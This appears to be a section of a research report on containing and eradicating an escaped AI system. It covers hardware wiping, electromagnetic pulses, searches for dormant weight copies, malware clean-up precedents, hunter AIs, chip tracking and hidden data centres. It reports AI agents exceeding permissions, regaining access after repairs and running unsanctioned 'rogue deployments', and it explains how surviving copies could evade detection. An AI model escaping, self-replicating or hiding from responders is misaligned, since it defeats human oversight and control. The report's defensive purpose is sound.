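In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya includes memory wiping as an optional safeguard in a treaty between hostile states. He says the verifier must rule out help from other machines, either by timing or by disconnecting them. Timing is difficult inside a data centre, where a server takes roughly 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds to read its own memory and only one or two to fetch data from a neighbour. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a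 network probe can detect the difference. He also asks what kinds of cheating the spare space in flash drives might allow.

If the owner cooperates, an erasure proof probably adds little once the drives have been removed and erased with trusted equipment. It would be more useful to an outsider who had to check a machine without trusting its owner or its software.

In either case, wiping is much cheaper than buying new machines. Suppose, for illustration, that a cluster has 10,000 chips, which each rent for $3 an hour and cost $30,000 to replace. A 24-hour wipe would cost $720,000 in lost use, while new chips would cost $300 million and take time to arrive. This favours wiping unless there is good evidence that something would survive it.

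### Two decisions to replace equipment

The Economic Development Administration (EDA), a small agency in the US Commerce Department, destroyed equipment without such evidence. After a malware warning in December 2011, a misunderstanding with the department's security staff led EDA to believe that 146 of its components might be infected. The department's inspector general reported in 2013 that the warning had concerned only two.

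EDA cut its systems off from the department's network and spent more than $2.7 million on its response. It destroyed about $170,000 worth of equipment, including printers, cameras, keyboards and mice. It stopped because it ran out of money, and it intended to destroy over $3 million worth more when it had the funds.

Outside specialists had searched for months and found no sign of unusually persistent malware, but EDA wanted a guarantee that no infection remained. The inspector general explained that the specialists couldn't give one because they would have had to prove that an infection could not exist. A team looking for a hidden copy of an AI system could easily make the same demand.

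Barracuda Networks had much better grounds for replacing hardware in 2023. Intruders had been exploiting a flaw in its email-filtering appliances since October 2022. Barracuda issued a patch in May, then told affected customers in June to replace their appliances whether or not they had installed it. In August the FBI said that the patches were ineffective and that it was still seeing intrusions.

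Even replacing the appliances could fail. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, found malicious code in their configuration data, so a customer who saved the old settings and loaded them onto a new appliance could infect it. An AI developer could likewise compromise new hardware by restoring a backup that contains a program left by an agent.

Barracuda knew which appliances were affected and had evidence that intruders had kept their access after the patch. The appliances were also fairly cheap to replace. EDA had little evidence of infection and destroyed devices, such as computer mice, that were very unlikely to matter. An escaped AI system might do far more harm than ordinary malware, so responders could reasonably spend more than EDA did. They would still need to check which machines the system had reached before destroying any.

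### Destruction when copies exist elsewhere

In July 2013, staff at the Guardian used drills and angle grinders to destroy computer equipment in the basement of the newspaper's London office while two technicians from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, watched. The equipment held secret files leaked by Edward Snowden. The newspaper had already told officials that copies existed abroad, and it continued its reporting from the United States.

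British officials had argued that a foreign power might steal the files from the London office. Destroying the hardware there removed that risk but did not affect the other copies.

Responders to an AI escape could end up in the same position without knowing that other copies existed. In the earlier worked example, the probability that a copy had left the developer's network was about 20%. Destroying every machine in the developer's data centre would remove any copy hidden there, but it would not change that probability. If responders also destroyed the logs, they would lose their best way to find out whether a copy had left.

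### Destroying electronics over a wide area

To destroy a copy without finding it, a government would have to destroy nearly all the hardware that could hold it. Of the extreme options Vermeer studies, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) comes closest to this. A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces the pulse, which can damage electronics and power grids across a large area. Vermeer concentrates on the first and fastest part of the pulse, which is the most relevant for damaging electronics.

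At its strongest, the field reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, which puts 500 volts across a conductor 1 centimetre long and may destroy small components. But a metal-sided building without windows reduces the field tenfold, so the same conductor inside would get about 50 volts. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, which would reduce the damage further.

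He argues that HEMP would be a viable option only if four assumptions held:

1. The pulse would do enough damage to the electronics that matter. Vermeer thinks nobody can know this without setting one off.
2. The United States would have enough suitable warheads, and enough missiles to deliver them.
3. The attack would harm the AI's ability to reach its goals more than it harmed people's efforts to survive. An AI with shielded robots or backups might recover faster than people could.
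4. Other nuclear powers would not strike back. Without prior agreement, the attack would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war.

The number of warheads needed is a serious problem. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the electromagnetic field stays above three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. A larger bomb doesn't help much, because the field strength levels off as the yield increases.

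Covering a tenth of the Earth's land, or about 15 million square kilometres, would therefore take about 150 detonations. They would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and nobody knows how long that takes. Vermeer offers this as an extreme example. Fewer would be needed if weaker fields did enough damage, or if the targets were only one country's data centres.

Using electromagnetic pulses looks even less promising against hidden copies. After 150 detonations, nine-tenths of the world's land would still be outside the strongest fields, and covering all of it at the same rate would take about 1,500 detonations. Long cables pick up more of the pulse, and a device's vulnerability depends partly on whether it is switched on, so an unplugged drive in a cupboard is probably one of the least vulnerable electronic devices in the area.

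HEMP would thus do the most damage to power lines and equipment in use, including the equipment people need for the search. It would probably do the least damage to a dormant copy. The assumption that HEMP would harm the AI more than people looks very weak if the AI has stored copies of itself. Vermeer considers HEMP highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances, and even this may overstate its usefulness when the aim is to remove every copy.

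### Strikes on data centres

Vermeer also briefly considered physical strikes on power and computing sites and attacks with high-powered microwaves. He set both aside because they would be hard to extend worldwide. That is a good reason to leave them out of a paper on global options, but it doesn't show whether a strike on one building could work.

Some strategists propose strikes on data centres for a different purpose, which is to stop a rival state from building an AI powerful enough to dominate other countries. Under a doctrine called mutual assured AI malfunction, a state would sabotage a rival's project if it seemed close to producing such an AI. The state would start with covert measures and could go as far as bombing the data centre. Supporters hope the threat alone would stop rivals from trying.

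A strike of that kind can succeed even if copies of the weights survive. A leading AI project needs a very large number of chips, usually at sites that other governments can find, so destroying the chips could set the project back by months or years. The rival's government could also decide to give up.

A strike to eradicate an escaped system fails if one usable copy survives anywhere. It could also hit a cloud company that didn't know it was hosting the system and would have switched the machines off if asked. It would probably destroy the records showing where the system had sent other copies. The case for deterring a rival therefore barely supports bombing to remove a hidden copy. At most, a strike might stop a known running copy that was doing serious harm at a site whose operator couldn't or wouldn't shut it down.

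### Replacing everything, or never lifting containment

Gruetzemacher's two remaining options are to replace the network and computing equipment, which would give nearly complete confidence that the system is gone, or to keep containment in place permanently. He doubts that anyone would choose replacement except in a near-existential disaster.

Transferring old data safely may be a bigger obstacle than the price of new equipment. Organisations commonly replace their servers every five years or so anyway, but they transfer the old data to the new machines, and a dormant copy of the AI could move with it. To get rid of hidden copies, they would have to start with empty machines, keep them apart from the old ones and check everything before transferring it. Amodo has the same problem when it tries to wipe all the connected machines in a cluster at once, but here the problem would extend to whole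 countries.

The factories that make new chips and drives depend on existing computers, which would need checking before anyone could trust the replacements. Old drives would also remain in homes and offices unless governments collected them. Gruetzemacher's claim of nearly complete confidence is therefore plausible only if the replacement covers old drives and backups, which would make it even harder to carry out.

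Indefinite containment avoids this work, but it keeps costing money for as long as it lasts. If disconnecting a country's main cloud data centres cost $50 billion a week, as in the earlier invented example, a year would cost $2.6 trillion, and no government is likely to keep that up for long.

Cheaper restrictions could last much longer. Data centres could keep their limits on outgoing data, cloud companies could keep checking who rents large amounts of compute, and power stations could stay off the public internet. These restrictions would make it harder for a surviving copy to run or do damage. Somebody would have to maintain them for as long as a copy might exist, and they would become harder to justify with each year that passed without an incident.

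## Finding and removing copies on other people's machines

Responders have to find and remove every copy to lift restrictions safely instead of maintaining them for years. Gruetzemacher warns that otherwise the danger is likely to return when the machines come back into use.

Dormant copies make finding and removing an AI system much harder than containing it, because they give no sign of activity. If responders watch a network for a month and see nothing, they will learn very little more from a second month about whether a copy is stored on a drive. They have to read the drives, most of which belong to other people.

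### Three ways to search

| Search | What it catches | What it misses | Who has to cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare stored files with the known weights | Running and dormant copies on the drives searched | Encrypted files, distilled models and any drive nobody searched | Whoever owns or manages the storage |
| Look for the memory and chip use of a running model | Running copies, including altered ones | Dormant copies, and models small enough for one graphics card | Data centre operators, and their customers for a closer look |
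| Check cloud accounts | Hardware rented with stolen money or logins, or by customers nobody can identify | Copies on privately owned machines or inside an honest customer's account | Cloud companies, payment firms and often a court |

Comparing files can be quick if responders only want exact matches, because many storage services already keep a fingerprint of each file and could check it without rereading the file. Large models are usually split into smaller files, so responders would send out a fingerprint for each one, and any match would be worth following up.

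If a service has no suitable fingerprints, it has to read all the data it stores. Suppose a company stores 1 million TB on 50,000 drives of 20 TB each. At 200 MB a second, reading one drive takes about 28 hours. The company could read all 50,000 at once, but customers could hardly use them during that time. At a tenth of that speed, customers would keep most of their service and the search would take about 12 days.

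Responders can also recognise many altered copies if the developer has kept the original. Further training and rounding usually change each number in the file only slightly, so comparing a few thousand numbers from a suspect file with those in the same positions in the original would normally show whether the two are related. The developer could do this without giving the storage company the whole model. But somebody first has to notice that the suspect file contains model weights, which is impossible if a customer has encrypted it with a key the company doesn't hold. Many businesses encrypt their files this way for ordinary reasons.

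Searching for a running model turns up too many candidates. A cloud company might have 50,000 groups of eight accelerators, with 30,000 of them running language models for paying customers. From outside, an escaped model looks much like the others, since they all fill the chips' memory and draw a lot of power. The company could set aside customers who rented the hardware before the escape and can say which model they are running. If that left 1,000 groups, someone would have to look inside those machines, with the customer's permission or a warrant.

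Account checks are the easiest place to start. A cloud company can list everyone who began renting large groups of accelerators after the earliest possible date of the escape, then look for false identities, stolen payment cards and logins the agents are known to have taken. The list will not include a copy that runs on an established customer's hardware without the customer's knowledge.

Hosting companies can help responders much more if they are told which machines to check. During the 2021 operation against the malware Emotet, the FBI told more than 20 American hosting companies about over 45 compromised internet addresses, according to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. It also notified authorities in more than 50 countries about hundreds of others. Investigators got these addresses by gaining access to a server that Emotet's operators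 used. After an AI escape, responders might have only the agents' logs. If the logs don't identify particular machines, responders could only ask companies to look for anything unusual, and a busy company would find that request far easier to put aside.

### Restarting in a diagnostic mode

Searching for copies is easier if the machines are already off. To take advantage of this, Gruetzemacher wants a diagnostic "safe mode" that machines would leave only after responders had verified that the threat was gone. He thinks this would be prudent for all systems. AI data centres, and possibly other computers, might get versions designed for a loss of control.

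He does not give a design, but ordinary computer forensics suggests how one might work:

1. The operator disconnects the machine from every network and starts it from trusted software on a separate device, so nothing on its own drives runs.
2. The diagnostic software reads the drives, compares the files with the known weights, and lists every program set to start automatically.
3. Staff check anything unexpected and preserve a copy as evidence before removing it.
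4. The machine goes back into service with limited network access, and the operator lifts the limits once the machines it depends on have also passed.

This procedure can find both dormant copies and copies that would have restarted with the machine, though altered firmware could still interfere with the check.

The drawback is delay. In the example above, reading the drives takes at least 28 hours before anyone examines a suspicious file, and hospitals and banks would be waiting. An operator could check the machines that hospitals and banks need first, but would then have to keep them apart from unchecked machines. Gruetzemacher wants to automate as much of the verification as possible, which would shorten the wait, but a mistake in the checking software would then affect every data centre using it.

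A diagnostic mode works best where one organisation controls thousands of similar machines. Home computers are much harder to check, because millions of people would have to obtain the software, run it and report the result honestly.

### Emotet came back

Police have been removing hostile software from other people's computers for years, and their results are the closest practical record for this kind of search. Emotet, one of their largest targets, was malware that criminals spread mainly through spam email and used to take over computers and install other malware. Investigators identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and January 2021, including more than 45,000 in the United States.

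Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes how authorities from eight countries took control of Emotet's servers in January 2021. Police replaced the malware on the servers with their own file, which infected computers were expected to download at their next scheduled update, so police did not have to find each computer. The file cut the computers off from the criminals but left any other malware in place.

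An uninstall command followed on 25 April. Europol confirmed that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office led the action, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. The command targeted roughly one million computers, according to WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021), and removed Emotet's services and the entry that started it automatically, but not other files or any malware that Emotet had brought in.

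For the American part of the operation, Newman's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* (2021) asked a federal court for a warrant. That rule lets one judge authorise a remote search of hacked computers across the country if they are in at least five federal court districts.

*Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) recorded new Emotet infections on 15 November 2021, less than seven months after the uninstall. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* called the comeback surprising because the uninstall had effectively wiped out the whole network of infected computers.

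But the people behind Emotet still had the program and could distribute it again. TU Braunschweig's *Warning* (2021) passed on a notice from the BSI, Germany's information security agency, that a new variant was arriving on machines already infected with another program, TrickBot. BSI (2021), which warned that new waves of attacks were likely, noted that Emotet had often installed TrickBot. On some of those machines, TrickBot may therefore have been left over from an earlier Emotet infection that the police had only partly cleaned up, though TrickBot also spread in other ways.

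A response to an escaped AI could fail in the same way. Responders might clean every hacked server but miss one set of weights held by a thief, or one program that can fetch another copy.

### What the FBI could reach with PlugX

Hackers working for the Chinese government used malware called PlugX to steal files. One version spread to computers around the world on USB flash drives. Its operators apparently abandoned the server that controlled it, and in September 2023 two researchers at the French security company Sekoia took over the server's internet address for $7.

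In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aimé and Meslay (2024) report that about 2.5 million IP addresses in more than 170 countries contacted their server over six months, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. These figures count IP addresses, not computers. A home computer can change its address many times in six months, and one address can serve a whole office.

The malware had a built-in command to delete itself, so when an infected computer made contact, the researchers could clean it with a single reply, which was the same for every computer. This left infected flash drives untouched. The researchers also designed a program that would clean a flash drive if it was plugged in at the time. Aimé and Meslay called this method "very intrusive" because it rearranged and deleted files on people's drives.

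The clean-up mostly used the simpler command. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* describes how Sekoia built a website where governments could choose which networks to clean, under the supervision of the Paris prosecutor and the French gendarmerie. Thirty-four countries asked for records of their infected networks and 22 were interested in cleaning them, but only ten did so. The clean-up sent 59,475 replies to 5,539 addresses, or about 11 to each, possibly because several computers shared an address or because flash drives reinfected cleaned computers.

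In the United States, the FBI tested the command to make sure it did not affect legitimate files, then used it under nine successive warrants between August 2024 and 3 January 2025. The Justice Department said this removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks.

At least 45,000 U.S. IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for the last warrant. The FBI wrote in December that it was still cleaning computers at "a consistent rate" and that many infected computers remained. The rate should have been falling if the FBI had been running out of infected computers to clean.

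These warrants covered only computers that contacted the server. The FBI had no way to find other infected computers and no authority to search them. Security Affairs reported that the worm could not be fully eradicated. The closest parallel to a dormant AI copy is an infected flash drive in a drawer, which neither cleaning method could reach.

The legal basis would only partly apply to an AI escape. A copy running on hacked computers in five districts would probably qualify for the same kind of warrant. A copy in a rented cloud account might not have damaged any computer, so investigators would need an ordinary warrant for the cloud company. They would find it harder still to persuade a judge to let them search every customer's files on the chance that a copy might be among them.

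The FBI also asked the court to let it delay telling owners until 11 January 2025, because publicity could have led the hackers to change the malware. Responders to an AI escape would face a similar choice. A public appeal would get many more drives checked, but it would also tell an adversarial system, or anyone helping it, what the searchers were looking for.

### Conficker outlived its operators

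The Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, and it infected millions of computers. A group of security companies, researchers and internet organisations, acting mostly by voluntary agreement, registered or blocked the domain names the worm used to receive instructions. This kept the operators from using most of the infected machines and let the group count the machines when they contacted those domains.

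Conficker accepted only commands that carried its operators' digital signature, so the group couldn't send it a command to delete itself, as the FBI later did with PlugX. The group had to rely on owners to clean their own computers. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten of Delft University of Technology reported in 2015 that nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, although the operators had abandoned the worm. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Infections had declined even more slowly than the number of machines running Windows XP, which people were replacing.

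Some internet providers may have seen no reason to bother their customers about a worm that nobody controlled. Providers could treat a dormant AI copy the same way after a year or two without an incident.

### How far the comparison goes

A large model is much easier to find than malware because of its size. Malware like Emotet usually takes up less than 10 MB, so the 1.05 TB file in the earlier examples is at least 100,000 times as large. Hardly any of the 1.6 million computers infected with Emotet could run a trillion-parameter model at a useful speed, so searchers looking for a running copy can concentrate on data centres, which police chasing Emotet could not do.

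This advantage shrinks with smaller models. Gruetzemacher describes a possible "swarm" of modestly capable agents that copy themselves across cloud servers, home computers and other devices. Together they would be hard to eradicate because they would be widespread and could adapt. A swarm of 10 GB models would resemble Conficker much more than one very large model would.

The comparison between malware and an AI system is weakest on adaptation. The clean-ups worked because the malware kept following fixed instructions. PlugX kept contacting the same address for years after its operators had apparently left, and its encryption was weak enough for outsiders to send it commands. An AI system might change its behaviour after losing some of its copies. It also might not contact any server that responders could take over, in which case they would have to find the machines running it some other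 way.

Missing some machines is also more acceptable with malware than with a dangerous AI system. The PlugX operation was worth doing even though many computers remained infected, but a single surviving copy of the AI might be enough to start the problem again.

### Digital vermin

Vermeer considers whether AI could do the work that police and computer owners do slowly. He thinks AI tools are more likely to succeed than electromagnetic pulses or an internet shutdown, though he stresses that they are highly speculative. One such tool is digital vermin, an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist.

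Digital vermin would be self-copying programs that spread to the same computers as the rogue AI and use up the processing power with pointless calculations. Vermeer compares this to introducing a pest into an ecosystem that another species is taking over. He lists the minimum requirements:

- They must be able to break into new systems, stay there and run their own processes. Vermeer thinks this would be practical by the time anyone wanted to use them, because the rogue AI would presumably have the same skills.
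- They must be able to modify themselves well enough to spread to new environments and compete with the rogue AI. He is unsure that this is possible against a powerful system, which might eradicate them or have protected its machines in advance.
- Ideally, they should have a built-in kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards. Vermeer treats this as optional, because stopping the AI could take priority over recovery, and because the AI might find the switch and use it.

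Leaving out the kill switch would be a serious step, because the people in charge would be releasing software designed to survive attempts to remove it. Conficker remained on nearly a million machines even though it was not designed to evolve.

Vermin would also not affect a dormant copy, because it uses no processing power. They might even make running copies harder to find, since searchers look for chips that are busy without a good reason, and vermin would keep a great many chips busy. Gruetzemacher suggests that the competition for resources could help identify the rogue AI. That might work if the AI visibly fought back, but it would probably lose less by waiting.

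### Hunter/killer AI

Vermeer's other tool, a hunter/killer AI, would look for the rogue AI on the systems it had reached and remove it. The hunter/killer would need the same ability to break into systems, and it would have to defeat an adaptive opponent with considerable computing resources. It would also have to stay under human control or be reliably aligned with human aims.

Vermeer suspects these last two requirements may be incompatible. A hunter that waits for permission at every step could lose to an opponent that doesn't wait, while one with full independence might become another rogue AI. He considers using other AI systems as guardrails to watch the hunter, but they might also hold it back. Gruetzemacher thinks an effective hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as the system it hunts.

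The developer might have trouble finding an AI system it could trust to hunt for the copies. In July, several of OpenAI's models went beyond what they were allowed to do, so a system trained in much the same way as the escaped one might share the fault that caused the escape.

Vermeer points out that the hunter would have far more computing power than the rogue AI. The rogue AI would have to collect it from scattered machines whose owners were trying to keep it out, while governments could give the hunter entire data centres. If the rogue AI had 80 chips and the hunter had 10,000, the hunter could run 125 times as many instances of a similar model. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions needed to keep the hunter under control, if an AI system's capability depends on how much compute it has.

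That argument is persuasive for the parts of the job that more instances can speed up. Thousands of them could read logs, examine suspicious accounts and compare files much faster than human investigators. But extra compute doesn't help when a drive is unplugged or a foreign government won't allow a search. The hunter also has to find every copy, because the rogue AI survives if even one is missed. And if the authorities have shut down data centres to contain the rogue AI, they would have to keep some clean ones running for the hunter.

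Vermeer and Gruetzemacher disagree about when to use a hunter AI against the rogue system. Vermeer suggests sending AI tools after it first, then shutting down the internet to limit whatever survives. Gruetzemacher would contain the system first, because a hunter can't cut off power or networks as quickly as people can, and then use the hunter to neutralize it. Gruetzemacher's order seems safer because it doesn't leave the rogue AI free to spread while the hunter works. However, a hunter that travels over networks can't reach machines that responders have disconnected. It would have to work inside a diagnostic restart, one group of machines at a time, or responders would have to reopen some connections for it.

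### The Welchia worm

Somebody has already used one program to remove another from other people's computers. In August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm began spreading through a flaw in Windows, a second worm, called Welchia or Nachi, began entering computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's fix and looked for more computers to enter.

Welchia removed Blaster from many machines, but its search for more machines to infect flooded networks with traffic. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and slowed the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. In September an infection disabled the State Department's system for checking visa applicants for several hours. Welchia's unknown author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004 but had no evident way to stop it sooner.

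Removing Blaster was an easier task for Welchia than a hunter/killer AI would face, because Blaster didn't adapt or resist. Welchia still caused serious disruption, mostly because of how it spread. Its author was anonymous and careless about network traffic, so a government that tested its tool and limited its speed could expect to cause less disruption. But testing a tool against Blaster would have been fairly simple because Blaster always behaved the same way, while nobody could fully test a hunter against an AI system that might change its methods.

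A hunter that carried its own weights from machine to machine could leave a copy of a powerful model on each one, and responders would have to search for those copies too after the crisis. They could avoid this by keeping the hunter's weights in a guarded data centre and having it examine other machines through connections that the machines' owners had approved. They could then stop the hunter by shutting the model down.

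Such a hunter would be slower and reach fewer machines than the one Vermeer describes. It should also report what it finds before deleting anything, so that investigators keep the evidence.

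## Watching for copies that were missed

Even a careful search leaves some drives unread, so responders also have to plan for a copy that survives it. They can try to keep that copy small, short of money and easy to detect. The copy has to be running to do harm, and that takes chips, money to pay for them, and enough time before anyone interferes.

### What a surviving copy needs

METR uses the term "rogue replication" for AI systems that can acquire and keep the resources they need to run without people, and evade attempts to shut them down. The Palisade experiment tested only part of this. An agent that gets a machine by copying itself onto a vulnerable server loses that machine if the owner notices the extra load and reinstalls everything.

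In November 2025, METR thought it very unlikely that OpenAI's models would manage rogue replication within six months if progress stayed on trend. METR measures models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, and METR's worst-case projection for April 2026 was about 13 and a half hours. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), citing METR, puts the level needed for autonomous replication at tasks that take weeks. METR also pointed out that agents do worse outside tests. The same agents that solved hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

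The period covered by that forecast has ended, and METR's newer work is less reassuring. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies could redact their own information or leave the exercise without public notice, so METR may not have been able to publish everything it learned.

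The July incident at OpenAI fits this description fairly well. Agents got back in after a repair, but once the company tried hard to stop them, they lost most of their access within about a day. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second assessment for August to October 2026, which may show whether robustness has increased as METR expected.

How much a surviving copy could do depends heavily on how many chips it has. The usual unit is the H100, an Nvidia accelerator with 80 GB of memory. The 1.05 TB model in the earlier examples needs 14 H100s, so in practice it would run on two ordinary eight-chip servers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how visible hidden data centres of different sizes would be. The table combines its findings with some rough arithmetic.

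| H100-equivalent chips | Power | Rent for a year | Time to train a model like DeepSeek-R1 | What an outsider could see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | $420,000 | 20 years | Nothing unusual |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | $2.6 million | 3 years | Nothing unusual; it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | $26 million | 4 months | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
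| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | $263 million | 12 days | Large cooling equipment on a small building |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | $2.6 billion | 1 day | A site that is difficult to conceal |

The rent is based on $3 per chip per hour, as in the earlier example. Training DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum, training on *n* chips takes 10^10/*n* seconds. Real training would take longer because large groups of chips never work together with perfect efficiency.

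A copy with two servers can run, but it can't train a successor from scratch in any useful time. With 10,000 chips, it could do so in under two weeks. Keeping a copy small removes some of the worst possibilities, but it doesn't make the copy harmless. One server can run many agents at once, and running 700 agents, the number that attacked Hugging Face, might take no more than a few hundred chips, depending on the model. An operation of that size would be very hard to detect from outside.

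### Whether growth gives a copy away

People disagree about whether a rogue operation could grow without getting caught. Some argue that the more work the copies do, the more traces they leave. They think it may be hard to stop the copies from earning or stealing money, but much easier to stop them from spending it on compute. Others reply that chips are sold in too many places to prevent that spending, and that criminal networks have survived for years against police forces with far more resources. They claim that nobody could eliminate the copies completely, not necessarily that the copies would win a large share of the world's chips.

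A simple calculation suggests that as an escaped AI's operation spreads to more sites, responders become more likely to learn that it exists but less likely to remove all of it. Suppose an operation has 50 sites and each has a 2% chance of being discovered in any month. The chance that somebody discovers at least one site in the first month is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, compared with 2% if there were only one site. But if each discovery reveals nothing about the other sites, about 39 of the 50 will still be running a year later.

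Finding one site may well lead to others, because the sites have to exchange messages or share money. The Emotet investigators got hundreds of addresses from a single server this way.

Responders can also shrink the operation without finding every site. If the number of sites grows by 10% a month and responders then shut down 15% of them each month, 50 sites fall to about 22 within a year. If responders shut down only 5%, the number rises to about 85. These rates are invented, but they show why it helps to make chips hard to obtain. If the number of sites grows more slowly, responders can shut down a smaller share each month and still keep up. This doesn't apply to a dormant copy, which could restart the operation after responders had shut down the last site.

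### Checking customers and tracking chips

Cloud companies can make it harder for a copy to rent compute by checking customers' identities and, for large orders, asking what the hardware is for. An accomplice with genuine documents would still pass, as would a copy using an honest customer's hacked account. Providers that don't run these checks may be a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and found that only two included customer checks by compute providers. If the checks are voluntary, strict companies will lose some customers to lax ones, so strict checks probably won't last without regulation.

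Seven of the eight include a registry of where chips are. New chips are fairly easy to register because few companies make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that accelerators need. An inspector at those factories could record each chip and track it to a data centre.

Chips already sold are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Nearly all of those presumably belong to ordinary businesses, but if they were H100s, they could run about 62,000 copies of the 1.05 TB model, so the registry can't rule out a few dozen copies. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location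 may not be. Epoch AI has identified the facilities for only about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

Chips could also report their own location. A trusted computer would send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This could expose a chip smuggled to another continent. Barnett and colleagues rated the technology's readiness as low, and it would not help locate chips sold without it.

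Both measures establish where a chip is, which matters most if a copy needs smuggled or unregistered hardware. A copy on a hacked server in a registered data centre would pass both checks, so catching it requires inspecting what the chip is running.

### Looking for hidden data centres

A large data centre is hard to hide because it gives off so much heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large water chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Cooling towers on a small building therefore stand out in a satellite image.

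Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence that satellites can find data centres comes mostly from one open-source program, written by Joshua Clymer, that identifies them in images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they are relying on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Four missed data centres are also too few to establish the detection limit precisely.

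Electricity records become hard to use at about the same size. A 10-megawatt load that hardly changes between day and night is unusual, though many other data centres, cryptocurrency mines and some factories have one. By one estimate, there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. At 100 kilowatts, the candidates include millions of ordinary businesses. The two servers that could run the 1.05 TB model use about 16 kilowatts, so searching electricity bills for them would be hopeless without some other lead.

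Researchers outside government combine several of these signs. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI uses land-use maps, permits for gas turbines, and satellite and aerial images of cooling equipment. This works well for companies that apply for permits and aren't trying to hide anything.

Deliberate concealment weakens every method. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they say nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a MIRI report, argues that a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000, with each cluster drawing about 6 megawatts. Several such clusters might train a model together over a network, so the report recommends tracking chips instead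 of data centres. Neither source estimates the probability that investigators would find a cluster of a given size, which is what responders would most like to know.

These estimates mostly concern governments, which have land, power stations and people who keep secrets. An AI system without a government's help would have to get these some other way, so it would probably find a 5,000-chip site much harder to hide. The worrying case is a state that obtains a copy and decides to keep it.

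*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a hidden underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically possible, but only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. Such a site would be easiest to detect during construction, by watching the few manufacturers of pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. A surviving copy is very unlikely to commission one, but watching for construction also makes sense on land, where large orders of chips and transformers are easier to notice than a finished building.

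More efficient chips will also make the search harder. The MIRI report says that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the work of a 10-megawatt site would need about 2.4 megawatts after three years, well below the size at which Clymer's program began to miss buildings.

### Inspection under a treaty

MIRI's proposed international agreement goes much further than any registry. Scher and colleagues describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training models above 10^24 calculations, and approve and monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24. Police and intelligence agencies would locate existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity monitoring and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and could also carry out challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected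 sites.

No one would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The 1.05 TB model needs almost exactly that many, so a copy could run at full speed on hardware that its owner could keep without inspection.

Scher and colleagues want the agreement to stop people from training superintelligence, and 16 chips are far too few for that, so this gap isn't really a flaw. But responders couldn't simply use the agreement to find an escaped model. Lowering the limit to, say, four chips would bring in a great many universities, hospitals and small companies, and would still miss small distilled models.

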